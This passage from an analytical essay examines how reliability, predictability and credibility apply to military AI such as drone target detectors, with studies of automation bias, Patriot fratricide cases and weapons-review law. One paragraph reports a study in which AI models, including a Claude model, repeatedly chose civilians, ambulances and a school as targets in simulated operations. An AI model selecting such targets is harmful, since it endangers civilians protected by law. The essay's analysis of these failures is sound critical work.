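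This can make it impossible to maintain a reliability claim for the drone. At 20 trials a day, a team needs about 150 days to support a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability. If the maker updates the detector every month, the team will never finish the trials for any version. The maker could update less often, but known faults would then remain in the drone for longer, giving the enemy more time to exploit them.

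Not every change should reset the count of trials. If the maker changes only the colour of a menu, the old trials are still good evidence about the detector, provided someone can show that the menu and the detector share nothing important. If the detector itself changes, the team can replay the recorded pictures from old flights through the new version, which takes little effort and will catch many new errors. But a drone that turns back at different hedges will take different pictures, so some new flights are necessary.

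The problem is worse for large language models because their makers replace them often. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, says the Pentagon's strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. It also says the old practice of testing once and deploying forever does not work for models that change constantly. Running 20 independent trials a day for 30 days would give 600 trials, which, if all succeeded, would support a reliability of about 99.5 per cent for one task.

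New surroundings invalidate a count for a different reason. The drone is the same, but *P*(*x*) in the formula above has changed, and the new mix may include situations that nobody tested. A count of 2,995 summer trials without a failure doesn't show how reliable the drone is in snow. Unfamiliar data also makes its behaviour hard to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious possibility. A weapon may be trained on data from many climates, but if its developers keep adjusting it after tests in temperate Europe, it can get worse in the tropics, where nobody is testing it. The example is hypothetical, but developers who tune any product to one test site run the same risk.

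### When half the alerts are wrong

Suppose the drone photographs 10,000 objects, of which 100 are armoured vehicles and the rest are things like cars, tractors and sheds. It correctly identifies 99 per cent of the armoured vehicles and 99 per cent of the other objects. It reports 99 of the 100 armoured vehicles, but it also wrongly reports 1 per cent of the other 9,900 objects as armoured vehicles, which is another 99. The analyst receives 198 alerts, and half of them are wrong.

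Nothing has gone wrong with the drone. The false alerts are numerous because there are so many more objects that could cause one. If *s* is the share of armoured vehicles that the drone reports, *f* is the share of other objects it reports by mistake, and π is the share of all objects that are armoured vehicles, then the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Engineers call this share precision, and they call *s* recall. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects were armoured vehicles, precision would fall to about 9 per cent. If 1,000 were, it would rise to about 92 per cent. An army that tests the drone on a range full of tanks will therefore find its alerts correct much more often than an analyst watching a quiet district will.

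The 99 per cent figure is nearly useless here, because a drone that never reported anything would also be right about 9,900 of the 10,000 objects. To make nine in ten alerts correct while still finding 99 of the 100 armoured vehicles, the maker would have to cut false reports from 1 per cent of other objects to about 0.11 per cent. It could more easily reach nine in ten by raising the score an object needs before the drone reports it, but the drone would then miss more armoured vehicles.

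Precision measured in one place can also mislead when applied to another. In a chapter on unreliable AI in Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Gadek cites a satellite vehicle counter from 2020 with a precision above 85 per cent and a recall of 76.4 per cent. Suppose it covers an area with 1,000 vehicles, finds 764 of them and makes about 135 false detections. Over an area with the same clutter but only 100 vehicles, it would find about 76 and still make about 135 false detections, so its precision would fall to about 36 per cent. Gadek expects analysts to spend time dismissing false alerts from such a system.

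A detector that looks at the same hay trailer twice will tend to make the same mistake, so having the drone re-examine its 198 alerts would remove fewer false ones than if its errors were independent. With independent errors, about 98 true alerts and one false one would remain. A heat camera or a human analyst would help more than a second look by the drone, because each is likely to make mistakes about different objects.

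Armies sometimes aim instead for agreement with human analysts. In Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI*, officers speaking after a 2026 exercise in Europe hoped to raise agreement between AI and human assessments to as much as 90 to 95 per cent. One expected to have to process more than 1,500 targets a day, which at 95 per cent agreement would leave more than 75 disagreements a day for somebody to settle. Agreement can also be high simply because few objects are targets. The drone that never reports anything would agree with a perfect analyst on 99 per cent of the objects in the example above. An army should therefore measure agreement only on objects that the AI or the analyst called a target.

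### Reliability for a task and a user

A reliability figure therefore depends on more than the machine. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (*Ethics and Armed Forces*, 2024), Nathan Wood argues that no weapon is reliable or unreliable in general, only for a given task in the hands of a given user. He is responding to critics who hold that autonomous weapons are too unreliable at telling combatants from civilians to be lawful.

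Wood's main example is a rifle, which counts as reliable simply if it does not jam. It may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, but jam more often in a temperate forest and more often still in a swamp or a sandy desert, so no single figure describes its reliability. The user matters as well, since a trained marine clears the sand out of the breech and an untrained civilian may not. Wood also argues more generally that reliability must depend on the user, because a system has to be predictable to be reliable, and how predictable it is depends on who is predicting. He concludes that reliability assessments are unlikely to support sweeping conclusions about autonomous weapons, and should guide particular uses instead.

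Reliability is specific to a task, and the engineering definition already includes this under "required function" and "stated conditions", but people still forget it when they read test results. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested models on military pictures but merged tanks, lorries, cars and buses into one class called "vehicle". That was sensible because the researchers wanted to test models trained on civilian data. But even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell a tank from a bus, which is what the drone's analyst needs.

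The part about users is more complicated, because two operators of the same drone may get different results if one flies it over woods or lets the lens get dirty. They may also want different things from it, as the analyst and the missile crew did. With a language model, even the wording of a question can matter. Zhao cites an experiment on an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, in which changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Two analysts who put the same question to it in different formats could easily have got different answers.

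I think the user's effect on reliability does, by definition, belong under "stated conditions". Sand affects the rifle in the same way whoever holds it, and the marine only keeps the sand out, so reliability belongs to the rifle in a given state of cleanliness. But this definition doesn't help much in practice, because testers usually record the weather and the height, and seldom record how tired the crew was or how long it had trained. If they test the drone with the maker's best pilots, the result will not hold for conscripts. Wood's wording at least makes the omission visible.

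Wood's general argument is weaker. A drone that gets one report in 1,000 wrong, at random, is reliable, even though no user can foresee which one. Wood says in a note that opaque systems such as assault dogs may be highly reliable despite their potential for unpredictable action. He may mean only that a user must be able to expect success, which is compatible with surprises. But in that case an operator's ignorance gives her less reason to rely on the drone without making the drone less reliable. Users still matter because they change the conditions the drone meets and how well it works, not because they differ in how well they can predict it.

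Broad conclusions about reliability are possible even though it is relative to task and user. If tests showed that no available system could recognise surrendering soldiers under any realistic conditions, whoever operated it, critics could fairly say that autonomous weapons are unreliable for that task. Wood's argument reasonably requires critics to name the task and look at the evidence, but the same requirement applies to anyone who claims that the weapons are reliable.

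Makers could also use this point to blame users. If a missile homes in on a civilian transmitter, Wood attributes the error to the people who fired it where they should not have. That is fair if they knew about the limitation. But a maker could describe almost any failure as incompetent use afterwards, so the conditions of use and the level of training required have to be in writing before the drone is sold.

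### Recent evidence from military tasks

Reliability problems in military equipment predate AI. The National Academies study reports that in fiscal year 2011, 9 of 15 American defence systems under review missed their reliability thresholds. Many of the newer failures are errors of recognition, which a mechanic cannot find by inspecting a drone. Armed forces publish few figures on these errors, so much of the recent evidence comes from researchers who test software on sets of images.

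*What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* reports tests of detectors that find drones in heat-camera images, a task that matters to air defence units. The researchers tested the detectors on the image collection they had been trained on and on others. They scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding targets without raising false alarms. On unfamiliar collections, the average score ranged from 0.705 on the easiest to 0.027 on the hardest, where the detectors were practically useless. The detectors also missed more than half of the targets at the confidence threshold the researchers used. Some of the variation may come from differences in how the cameras represent heat, but the researchers could not separate this from the effects of angle and scene. The cause hardly matters to a buyer if a score on one collection does not predict performance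 on another.

These results are for small flying objects, and armoured vehicles are bigger. But *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds similar obstacles to detecting vehicles with infrared cameras on drones, because the available datasets vary widely in time of day, height, sensor and weather, even within a single dataset.

Detecting a vehicle is easier than identifying its type. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) used pictures of 15 classes of military vehicle, including the T-90 and Leopard 2 tanks, and also tested on camouflaged vehicles. Most were still easy to see under branches or netting, but the camouflage hid the details that distinguish similar types. A drone's commander could therefore mistake a friendly tank for an enemy one.

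The size of that test also limits what it could show about reliability. It had 432 ordinary pictures, or about 29 for each class. By the formula above, 29 successes out of 29 would support a claim of only 90 per cent reliability for that class. For one type of camouflage there were 69 pictures of four vehicles, about 17 each, so a perfect score would support about 84 per cent. The pictures came from the web and were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, unlike a drone's view of a tank. The study was meant to compare methods, so these limits are not faults in it, but nobody should quote such scores as the reliability of a weapon.

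Tests of general AI models give more alarming results, but with less detail about the test methods. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, a Russian-language news report from November 2026, summarises a study by the American company Vals AI in which leading American and Chinese models chose targets from drone and satellite pictures in simulated operations. The models often picked civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose a school in Minab, Iran, in 70 per cent of cases. A real American strike had hit the same school.

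The news report omits the number of runs and how often the models chose correctly, so readers cannot calculate the models' reliability from it. A scenario built around a school is also a deliberate search for faults, and schools will be rarer in ordinary use. But an error that recurs in seven runs out of ten is systematic, and taking a majority vote of several runs would make the wrong answer more likely.

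*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* cites HalluLens, a test in which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test is not a military one, and a model with access to good intelligence files might do much better. The commentary also reports that American forces used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign in 2026. An error rate of 1 per cent would have meant about ten wrong targets that day, but no figure for the actual number has been published.

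### The three criteria compared

One drone might work perfectly by day but mislabel everything at dusk, because long shadows disrupt its detector. Another might get one report in 1,000 wrong, at any time and for no reason that anyone can find.

| | Always fails at dusk | Fails at random, once in 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Perfect by day, zero at dusk | 99.9 per cent at any hour |
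| Predictability | Everyone who knows the fault can foresee each failure | The rate is known, but nobody can foresee a particular failure |
| Credible reports | Scores fall to almost nothing at dusk | Every report has a score of 99.9 per cent, including the wrong ones |
| Reports that are not credible | Scores stay at 95 per cent at dusk | Every report has a score of 60 per cent |

If 5 per cent of the first drone's reports come at dusk, its overall reliability is 95 per cent, much worse than the second's. Yet many commanders would prefer the first drone, because they can ground it at dusk and have a nearly perfect drone for the rest of the day. With the second drone, the commander has to accept the errors or have every report independently checked. Checking 1,000 reports to find one error is tedious work that people do badly.

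The enemy's response may reverse this preference. Once opposing tank crews learn that the first drone fails at dusk, they will move then, and its reliability in detecting them will fall from 95 per cent to nearly zero. Knowing that the second drone sometimes fails doesn't help them, because they can't time their movements to its failures. The commander might do best to fly the first drone by day and send out patrols at dusk, if he has enough of them.

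Credibility varies separately in both cases. The first drone's false scores at dusk would be dangerous to a new analyst but harmless to one who already ignores everything it sends after sunset. The second drone's score of 60 per cent would lead analysts to doubt reports that are almost always right.

The US Air Force program was neither reliable nor credible when it saw missiles from an unfamiliar angle, because it was inaccurate and very overconfident. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the general who described the program was not surprised by its low accuracy and was more worried by its confidence. He could predict the failure because he knew that the program had trained on a different view, but an analyst who saw only the score would have had no warning.

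## Who is vulnerable in each type of human-machine interaction

The general who knew the program's weakness could have kept people away from its mistakes, but an analyst who had only the score could not. How much harm a fault does, and to whom, therefore depends on how people share the work with the machine. For each arrangement, one can ask who depends on the machine, what they can lose, and whether they can see a failure coming and step in. Often the person who can step in is not the person at risk. An analyst can reject the drone's report, for example, but the patrol drives to the place it names.

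### Decision support

In decision support, the machine advises and a person decides, as with the drone that reports to an analyst. If she accepts a false report, she risks her career, while the patrol and anyone near the reported vehicle risk their lives. She can step in by rejecting the report, but it is harder for her to see a failure coming, because a false report looks like a true one and a missed vehicle produces no report. Credibility matters most here because she most needs reports and scores that deserve to be believed.

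People show automation bias when they rely on a machine more than its performance justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice despite evidence that it would do better than they would. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and identified each as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received a suggestion, randomly right or wrong, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

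Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of rounds that included a suggestion. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

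However, changing an answer is not always a sign of bias. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given an average of 2.5. Somebody who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested adviser. The 23 per cent also includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were at most 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often than the civilians. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, while its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent. The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent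 when it was not, but testing made little difference to how often the young civilians changed theirs.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their minds. Also, the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

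The percentages themselves carry over poorly to a military analyst today. The participants had nothing to lose, the AI was fictional, and it gave a bare label without the fluent reasons a language model can give. The adviser was also wrong about half the time, whereas an army would buy a drone that is usually right. Higher accuracy could make matters worse, because a review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of automation bias when the machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If an update cut the drone's false reports from 10 to 5 per cent, and the analyst, seeing fewer mistakes, caught 20 per cent of them instead of 60, the share of all reports that are false and get past her would stay at 4 per cent.

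Advice can also cause problems for a user without being wrong. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may start ignoring the AI or, just as dangerously, accept its advice without understanding it. The drone could cause the same problem if a hay trailer's score fluctuated around 0.8, so that an alert kept appearing and disappearing on the analyst's screen. Engineers could reduce this by raising an alert at 0.8 and clearing it only when the score falls below 0.6.

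### Remote operation

A person who operates a machine remotely makes the decisions but sees the situation only through its sensors. An operator flying a drone by hand from a distant base risks losing the drone and failing the mission, while the soldiers waiting for its pictures and the people under its flight path could be killed.

The operator can see many failures as they happen, such as a frozen picture or a falling battery level, and can respond as long as the radio link works, but delay slows the response. If the picture takes half a second to arrive and the operator's command takes half a second to return, a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour travels about 17 metres before it can respond to an obstacle, even if the operator reacts instantly. Jamming can cut the link altogether. The drone must then turn home, circle or land by itself, with nobody supervising it until the link returns.

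Because a person does the judging, the army mainly needs the aircraft and the link to work, so reliability is the most important criterion for the machine. Reliable equipment does not guarantee a good outcome. In February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada watched three vehicles in Afghanistan and described them to American special forces on the ground. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. The American military inquiry blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting. The soldiers who relied on those reports could not see the vehicles themselves, and the people in the vehicles did not know that anyone suspected them.

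### Supervision of an automatic system

Air defence batteries often work with a human "on the loop". The crew and the people the battery defends depend on it to shoot down missiles, and friendly pilots depend on it not to fire on them.

A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, ten days before another battery killed the F/A-18 pilot in April 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight matched the software's broad criteria. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no link to the wider picture of air traffic because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.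 Between the two accidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, so that battery's own crew was also vulnerable to its mistakes.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. The volume of air traffic also contributed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units. Friendly aircraft came into view millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill somebody. Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that campaign, so the two friendly aircraft made up about 18 per cent of their 11 engagements. The drone's false alerts among thousands of harmless objects arise in the same way.

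Requiring an operator's permission before each shot puts the people the system defends at risk. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by an American naval officer, opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set the ship's defences to wait for an operator's permission, as is usual in peacetime. The incoming missiles fly at three times the speed of sound and are only about five kilometres away when the alarm sounds, so the crew has less than five seconds to respond, and the missiles hit the ship. The timing is realistic. Montgomery adds that sailors who train in peacetime to trust human judgement over the machine may have to trust the machine to survive in war.

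Supervision also fails if the machine hands over a problem too late. Greenberg and Marble (2023), in *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming*, object to designs that assume a person will be ready to take over a task when the machine can no longer do it. The person may not be ready, because the purpose of autonomy was to let them do something else.

Predictability matters most for a supervisor with a minute to decide. She cannot investigate much, so she needs to know beforehand when the system tends to be wrong, such as when a friendly aircraft descends steeply towards its base.

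The Patriot cases apply to current systems better than the aircraft survey does, because they involved real operators and real deaths. Operators of air defences against drones may still have to judge a symbol on a screen in less than a minute. The remedy applies less well. The Patriot of 2003 followed written rules, so engineers could find and narrow the criteria that were too broad. A neural network has no such rules to edit, and retraining it may introduce new errors.

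### Teaming beside soldiers

Some machines work next to the soldiers who depend on them, such as a robot that clears a lane through a minefield or a small drone that searches houses before soldiers enter. The soldiers can be killed if the machine misses something, moves unexpectedly or draws fire. They can watch the machine move but cannot see a mine it missed. In principle they can stop and check the lane themselves, but under fire they may not have time.

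Soldiers who cross a lane after a mine-clearing robot depend above all on how often it does its job, so reliability is the most important criterion for them. If the robot finds 98 per cent of mines and a lane contains five, the probability that it finds all of them is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. In about one such lane in ten, the soldiers will walk over ground that still holds a mine. Predictable movement matters too, especially if the robot weighs several tonnes.

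*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested how people depend on a robot when they appear to be in danger. Each volunteer followed a guide robot through an unfamiliar building to a meeting room, and for half of them the robot made obvious mistakes on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot to an exit other than the one they had come in by, including those who had seen it fail minutes earlier. In small follow-up groups, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

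Konaev and colleagues, by contrast, report that people lower their trust too much after a machine makes a mistake. Time pressure may explain the difference, since people in smoke have little time to think about the robot's record. Physical presence may also matter, since people did lose trust after a failure in the researchers' earlier experiments with simulated robots. This is a reason for caution about any survey in which participants only imagine the danger, including the aircraft experiment.

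If half of the 26 had seen the robot fail, then 13 out of 13 followed it anyway. By the formula for clean trials, this supports a following rate of at least 79 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The figure applies only to volunteers like these, mostly students, who may have suspected that the fire was not real or that the researchers would keep them safe. Soldiers, by contrast, train together, have leaders and often know other ways out. Even so, it seems that an army should not count on one visible mistake to make soldiers stop following a machine under pressure.

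### Operation without supervision

Nobody supervises the version of the drone that reports straight to a launcher, or at least nobody can stop it in time. The commander and troops who rely on it to destroy enemy armour could lose the battle, and the commander may have to answer for unlawful deaths. Anyone near a possible target could be killed. After launch, no one can see a failure coming.

The length of time a fault goes unnoticed therefore matters a great deal. If the system attacks *r* targets an hour, a share *e* of them wrongly, and nobody can stop it for *T* hours, the expected number of wrong attacks is

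$$N = r\,e\,T$$

A system that attacks 20 targets an hour and gets 5 per cent of them wrong makes six wrong attacks in a six-hour mission. A supervisor who noticed the fault after an hour would limit them to about one. Ten launchers using the same software would make 60 wrong attacks in six hours. Landmines have no limit on *T*, so they still kill farmers decades after a war ends.

No experiment can safely measure what happens to people around such systems, and the three cases above all involved someone who could have refused to act. The commander cannot correct a mistake after launch, so he or she must foresee the effects beforehand. Predictability therefore matters most, and limits on area and time help by reducing the number of surprises and *T*.

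### People exposed without a choice

Like the family in the farmhouse, civilians near any of these machines are vulnerable even though they do not depend on them. They can also be harmed when operators trust a machine too little, which is part of the reason the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The official American inquiry found that the system's data showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending towards the ship. Telling crews to be more sceptical of machines would not have protected both the passengers on Flight 655 and the allied airmen, whom Patriot crews killed partly because they believed a machine too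 readily.

Reliability measurements can also leave out civilians. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, notes that a system might locate enemy vehicles and guide weapons to them very reliably without ever checking for civilians nearby. Suppose one system hits 95 of 100 vehicles, including all ten parked beside houses, while another holds fire at those ten and hits 85 of the rest. A test that counts only hits would rank the first higher, but the second is safer for the people in the houses. The army can fix this by including restraint near civilians in the system's required function.

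As allied troops, the Tornado's crew had accepted the dangers of war but had no say in the settings of an American battery. Their government, however, could exchange identification codes, agree on flight routes and hold an inquiry after the accident. Civilians cannot influence the system beforehand in these ways, and often no one investigates for them afterwards.

| Type or group | Who is exposed | What they can lose | Can they see a failure coming? | Can they step in? | Criterion that matters most |
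|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The analyst and the patrol | Her career, the patrol's lives | Rarely | The analyst can, if she has time | Credibility |
| Remote operation | The operator and soldiers awaiting pictures | The machine, the soldiers' lives | Often, through the picture and instruments | The operator can, while the link holds | Reliability |
| Supervision | The crew and those it defends | Their lives | Rarely, since they see only a symbol | The crew can, for seconds or a minute | Predictability |
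| Teaming beside soldiers | The soldiers | Their lives | They see its movements but not what it misses | Sometimes, but hardly under fire | Reliability |
| No supervision | The commander and supporting troops | The battle, the troops' lives | Only before launch | No | Predictability |
| Civilians in any type | People near a target | Their lives and homes | No | No | Predictability of effects |
| Allied troops in any type | Pilots and units nearby | Their lives | Rarely | Only through procedures agreed beforehand | Reliability in recognising friends |

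An arrangement can move from one row to another without anyone deciding to move it. Kahn and colleagues report that about twenty people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Suppose a unit of twenty, each working eight hours, had to handle 1,000 proposed targets a day. Each target would get less than ten minutes of one person's time, even if the unit had no other duties. This would formally be decision support, but an analyst who can only glance at a proposal has almost no say in the decision.

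### Mayer's three military uses

Armies can also sort machines by use. In *Trusting machine intelligence*, the Norwegian defence researcher Mayer (2023) distinguishes data integration and analysis, autonomous systems, and decision support. By decision support he mainly means software that helps commanders plan and run operations, so the drone's vehicle detector belongs in the first group. This Mayer is not the one who wrote with Davis about trust in organisations.

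He argues that people tend to trust data analysis too easily at first, partly because they may not notice that AI has shaped the picture they see. He suggests interfaces that show how good the underlying data are, but warns that people in a hurry may ignore them. Other sensors can sometimes provide a check.

People may start out distrusting machines they can see. Mayer cites an Australian study that found deep scepticism about autonomous weapons among service members. He thinks trust in such machines depends largely on training and experience. In one American research programme, a squad's robot displayed its planned actions and the reasons for them, which improved the soldiers' understanding of the situation.

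A commander who accepts a plan from planning software depends on the software, the sensors that informed it and the machines that will carry out the plan. Speed makes it harder to question the plan. In virtual experiments by the US Army, people who controlled swarms of drones managed them too closely and consistently lost to AI-controlled units. Mayer expects such results to tempt commanders to skip a sober assessment of whether the software deserves trust.

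He holds that the consequences of misplaced trust increase from data analysis to autonomous systems to decision support. This is plausible for the size of the harm, since a bad plan can endanger a whole brigade. But the ranking may lead an army to check data analysis least, and its mistakes pass into the other two. If the detector, the machines and the planning software are each independently right 95 per cent of the time, and nobody catches their errors, all three are right only about 86 per cent of the time. Data analysis also moves to the top of the ranking once its output goes straight to a launcher, so a buyer needs to know both the type of interaction and the use.

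### Working with machines as handlers work with animals

Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI in war should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers with combat dogs. Roff and Danks had already suggested handlers, but Wood extends the idea to the machine's whole life. He builds on research by Malle and Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to cover four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Wood thinks an opaque machine can earn trust in all of these except perhaps sincerity, because trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. He notes that pet owners may trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why animals act as they do.

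The handler would join during the system's training and try to trick it. A sergeant who has tested the drone's detector on trailers, tarpaulins and burnt-out tanks will have seen many of its mistakes before she depends on it. In the field, she would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, even if an officer had ordered the mission, and she would be responsible for the result. Afterwards she would help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. In the table's terms, she would be more likely to foresee a failure and would have clear authority to step in.

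Wood accepts several limits. A fault in networked software can affect many machines at once, whereas a dog makes its own mistakes. Dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, and machines through bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, so the handler has to learn different warning signs. A machine may give no warning, since a detector produces a wrong label in the same way as a right one. Handlers can also become dangerously attached to their machines. Wood repeats a report of an American bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests pairing the handler with the software, so that she can abandon the vehicle and the army can install the software in another machine.

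Wood calls the proposal a sketch and gives no experiment comparing handlers with ordinary operators. An army with 500 drones would need many handlers present while the drones are trained, which often happens once, at the maker's premises. Wood also relies on handlers' "gut feelings" when time is short. These could be accurate, but the army should compare them with ordinary operators' predictions.

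The hardest part is deciding how much responsibility the drone's handler should bear. A dog's handler can usually learn how her dog behaves, but the drone's handler cannot discover a flaw that the maker has hidden or that appears only in snow. If she must answer for everything the drone does, the maker and the general who bought it may escape blame. Wood's rule seems fair only if she has the test results, can refuse to use the drone without being punished, and shares responsibility with the people who built and chose it.

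### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Wood wants handlers to regard AI as a collaborator even if it is not an agent, because he thinks it is risky to treat an unpredictable machine like a hammer. But handlers can be vigilant without that attitude, as soldiers are with unstable explosives.

Greenberg and Marble write that autonomous systems "have nothing to lose, and nothing to gain". A machine's failure can injure, frighten or disappoint the people around it, but the machine suffers nothing. From this one could argue that a machine cannot be a teammate, because teammates must be vulnerable to one another and a machine cannot be vulnerable. Greenberg and Marble do not go quite so far. They speak of "machine teammates" themselves, and conclude mainly that judgement should remain with people, who are vulnerable and can feel responsible.

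The premise about machines holds for the drone. An enemy can shoot it down, and designers can program it to avoid this, but the army bears the loss. The premise about teammates is weaker, because people on the same team often face very unequal dangers. The Predator crew in Nevada was physically safe while working with special forces in Afghanistan who were not. The crew did risk harm to their careers and consciences, so a supporter of the argument could say that a teammate needs something at stake, even if it is not the same thing.

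A person with something at stake has a reason to take care, and others can see that she means what she says. If a soldier says a lane is clear and walks down it first, the others can infer that she believes it. A robot that goes first may find a mine by setting it off, but its starting down the lane is no evidence that the lane is clear, so that evidence has to come from test results. The people behind the machine can also put something at stake, as American Airlines did when the pilots' relatives joined the first flight.

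Much of teamwork does not depend on shared danger. Greenberg and Marble cite a definition of a team as two or more people, each with a role, who interact and depend on one another to pursue a common goal. The word "people" excludes machines, but a drone that searches ahead of a patrol and adjusts its route as the patrol moves can meet most of the rest of the definition. They also describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues in which participants sent more messages about the task when their partner, whether a person or a machine, was presented as a teammate instead of a tool. But participants sent acknowledgements and comments on performance only to human partners.

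A machine can have a role in a team, but it and its teammates cannot owe each other anything, so no soldier should cross open ground under fire to rescue a machine. This is also a reason for rules that leave decisions about other people's lives to someone who can be held responsible for those decisions.

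## The criteria in international rules on autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law already leaves decisions about attacks to people. Additional Protocol I addresses its duties of precaution to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which cannot refer to a weapon. Its rules on attacks don't mention predictability, reliability or credibility, but a commander could hardly follow them with a weapon that lacked all three.

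### What existing law already requires

The proportionality rule requires a commander to weigh the civilian harm he expects against the military advantage he anticipates, so he has to predict both. Suppose he wants to use the drone that reports straight to a missile launcher over a valley with eight enemy armoured vehicles and three inhabited farms. The warhead is dangerous within 60 metres and no armoured vehicle is within 200 metres of a farm, so the expected harm looks small. But if the drone might also report tractors, missiles could land in the farmyards. Unless he knows roughly how often the drone reports tractors, he cannot soundly estimate the harm or apply the rule.

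In September 2026, Utrecht University's delegation told the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons that the law presumes predictability, though it never lists it as a separate requirement. The delegation argued that precautions and proportionality depend on foreseeing an attack's effects (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, machine transcript).

Distinction depends more on reliability. Additional Protocol I bans attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but it sets no maximum error rate. An artillery shell that may land 100 metres from its target can be lawful against a battery in an empty desert and unlawful against the same battery beside a market. The drone's error rate therefore cannot show whether an attack would be lawful without information about what surrounds the targets.

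Credibility matters for the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. A commander who lets a drone's target label trigger a missile is relying on that label for verification. If the drone reports 95 per cent confidence but is right only 60 per cent of the time, he may sincerely believe he has done enough. Lawyers generally judge a commander by the information reasonably available to him at the time, so he might escape blame. An officer who knew the scores were wrong and did not tell him would be much harder to excuse.

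### Taking the drone and launcher through a weapons review

Article 36 of the Protocol obliges each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons, and the treaty does not prescribe a method.

The reviewer first decides what counts as the weapon. The army may have bought the drone as reconnaissance equipment and reviewed the missile years ago, but neither decision covers the two together. Once the software's label determines where the missile goes, the drone, its detector, the radio link and the launcher need a single review. This would be easy to miss because removing the analyst may take only a change of software settings.

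The reviewer then asks how the army expects to use the weapon. An answer such as "attacking armoured vehicles over open farmland, in daylight, on flights of up to four hours" gives her conditions against which to judge the evidence, whereas "destroying enemy armour" is too vague to test.

Some questions in a weapons review do not depend on autonomy. A state that has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions cannot adopt a missile that scatters bomblets. The reviewer must also ask whether the warhead causes unnecessary suffering. An ordinary explosive warhead for use against vehicles would normally pass this test, whatever software guides the missile.

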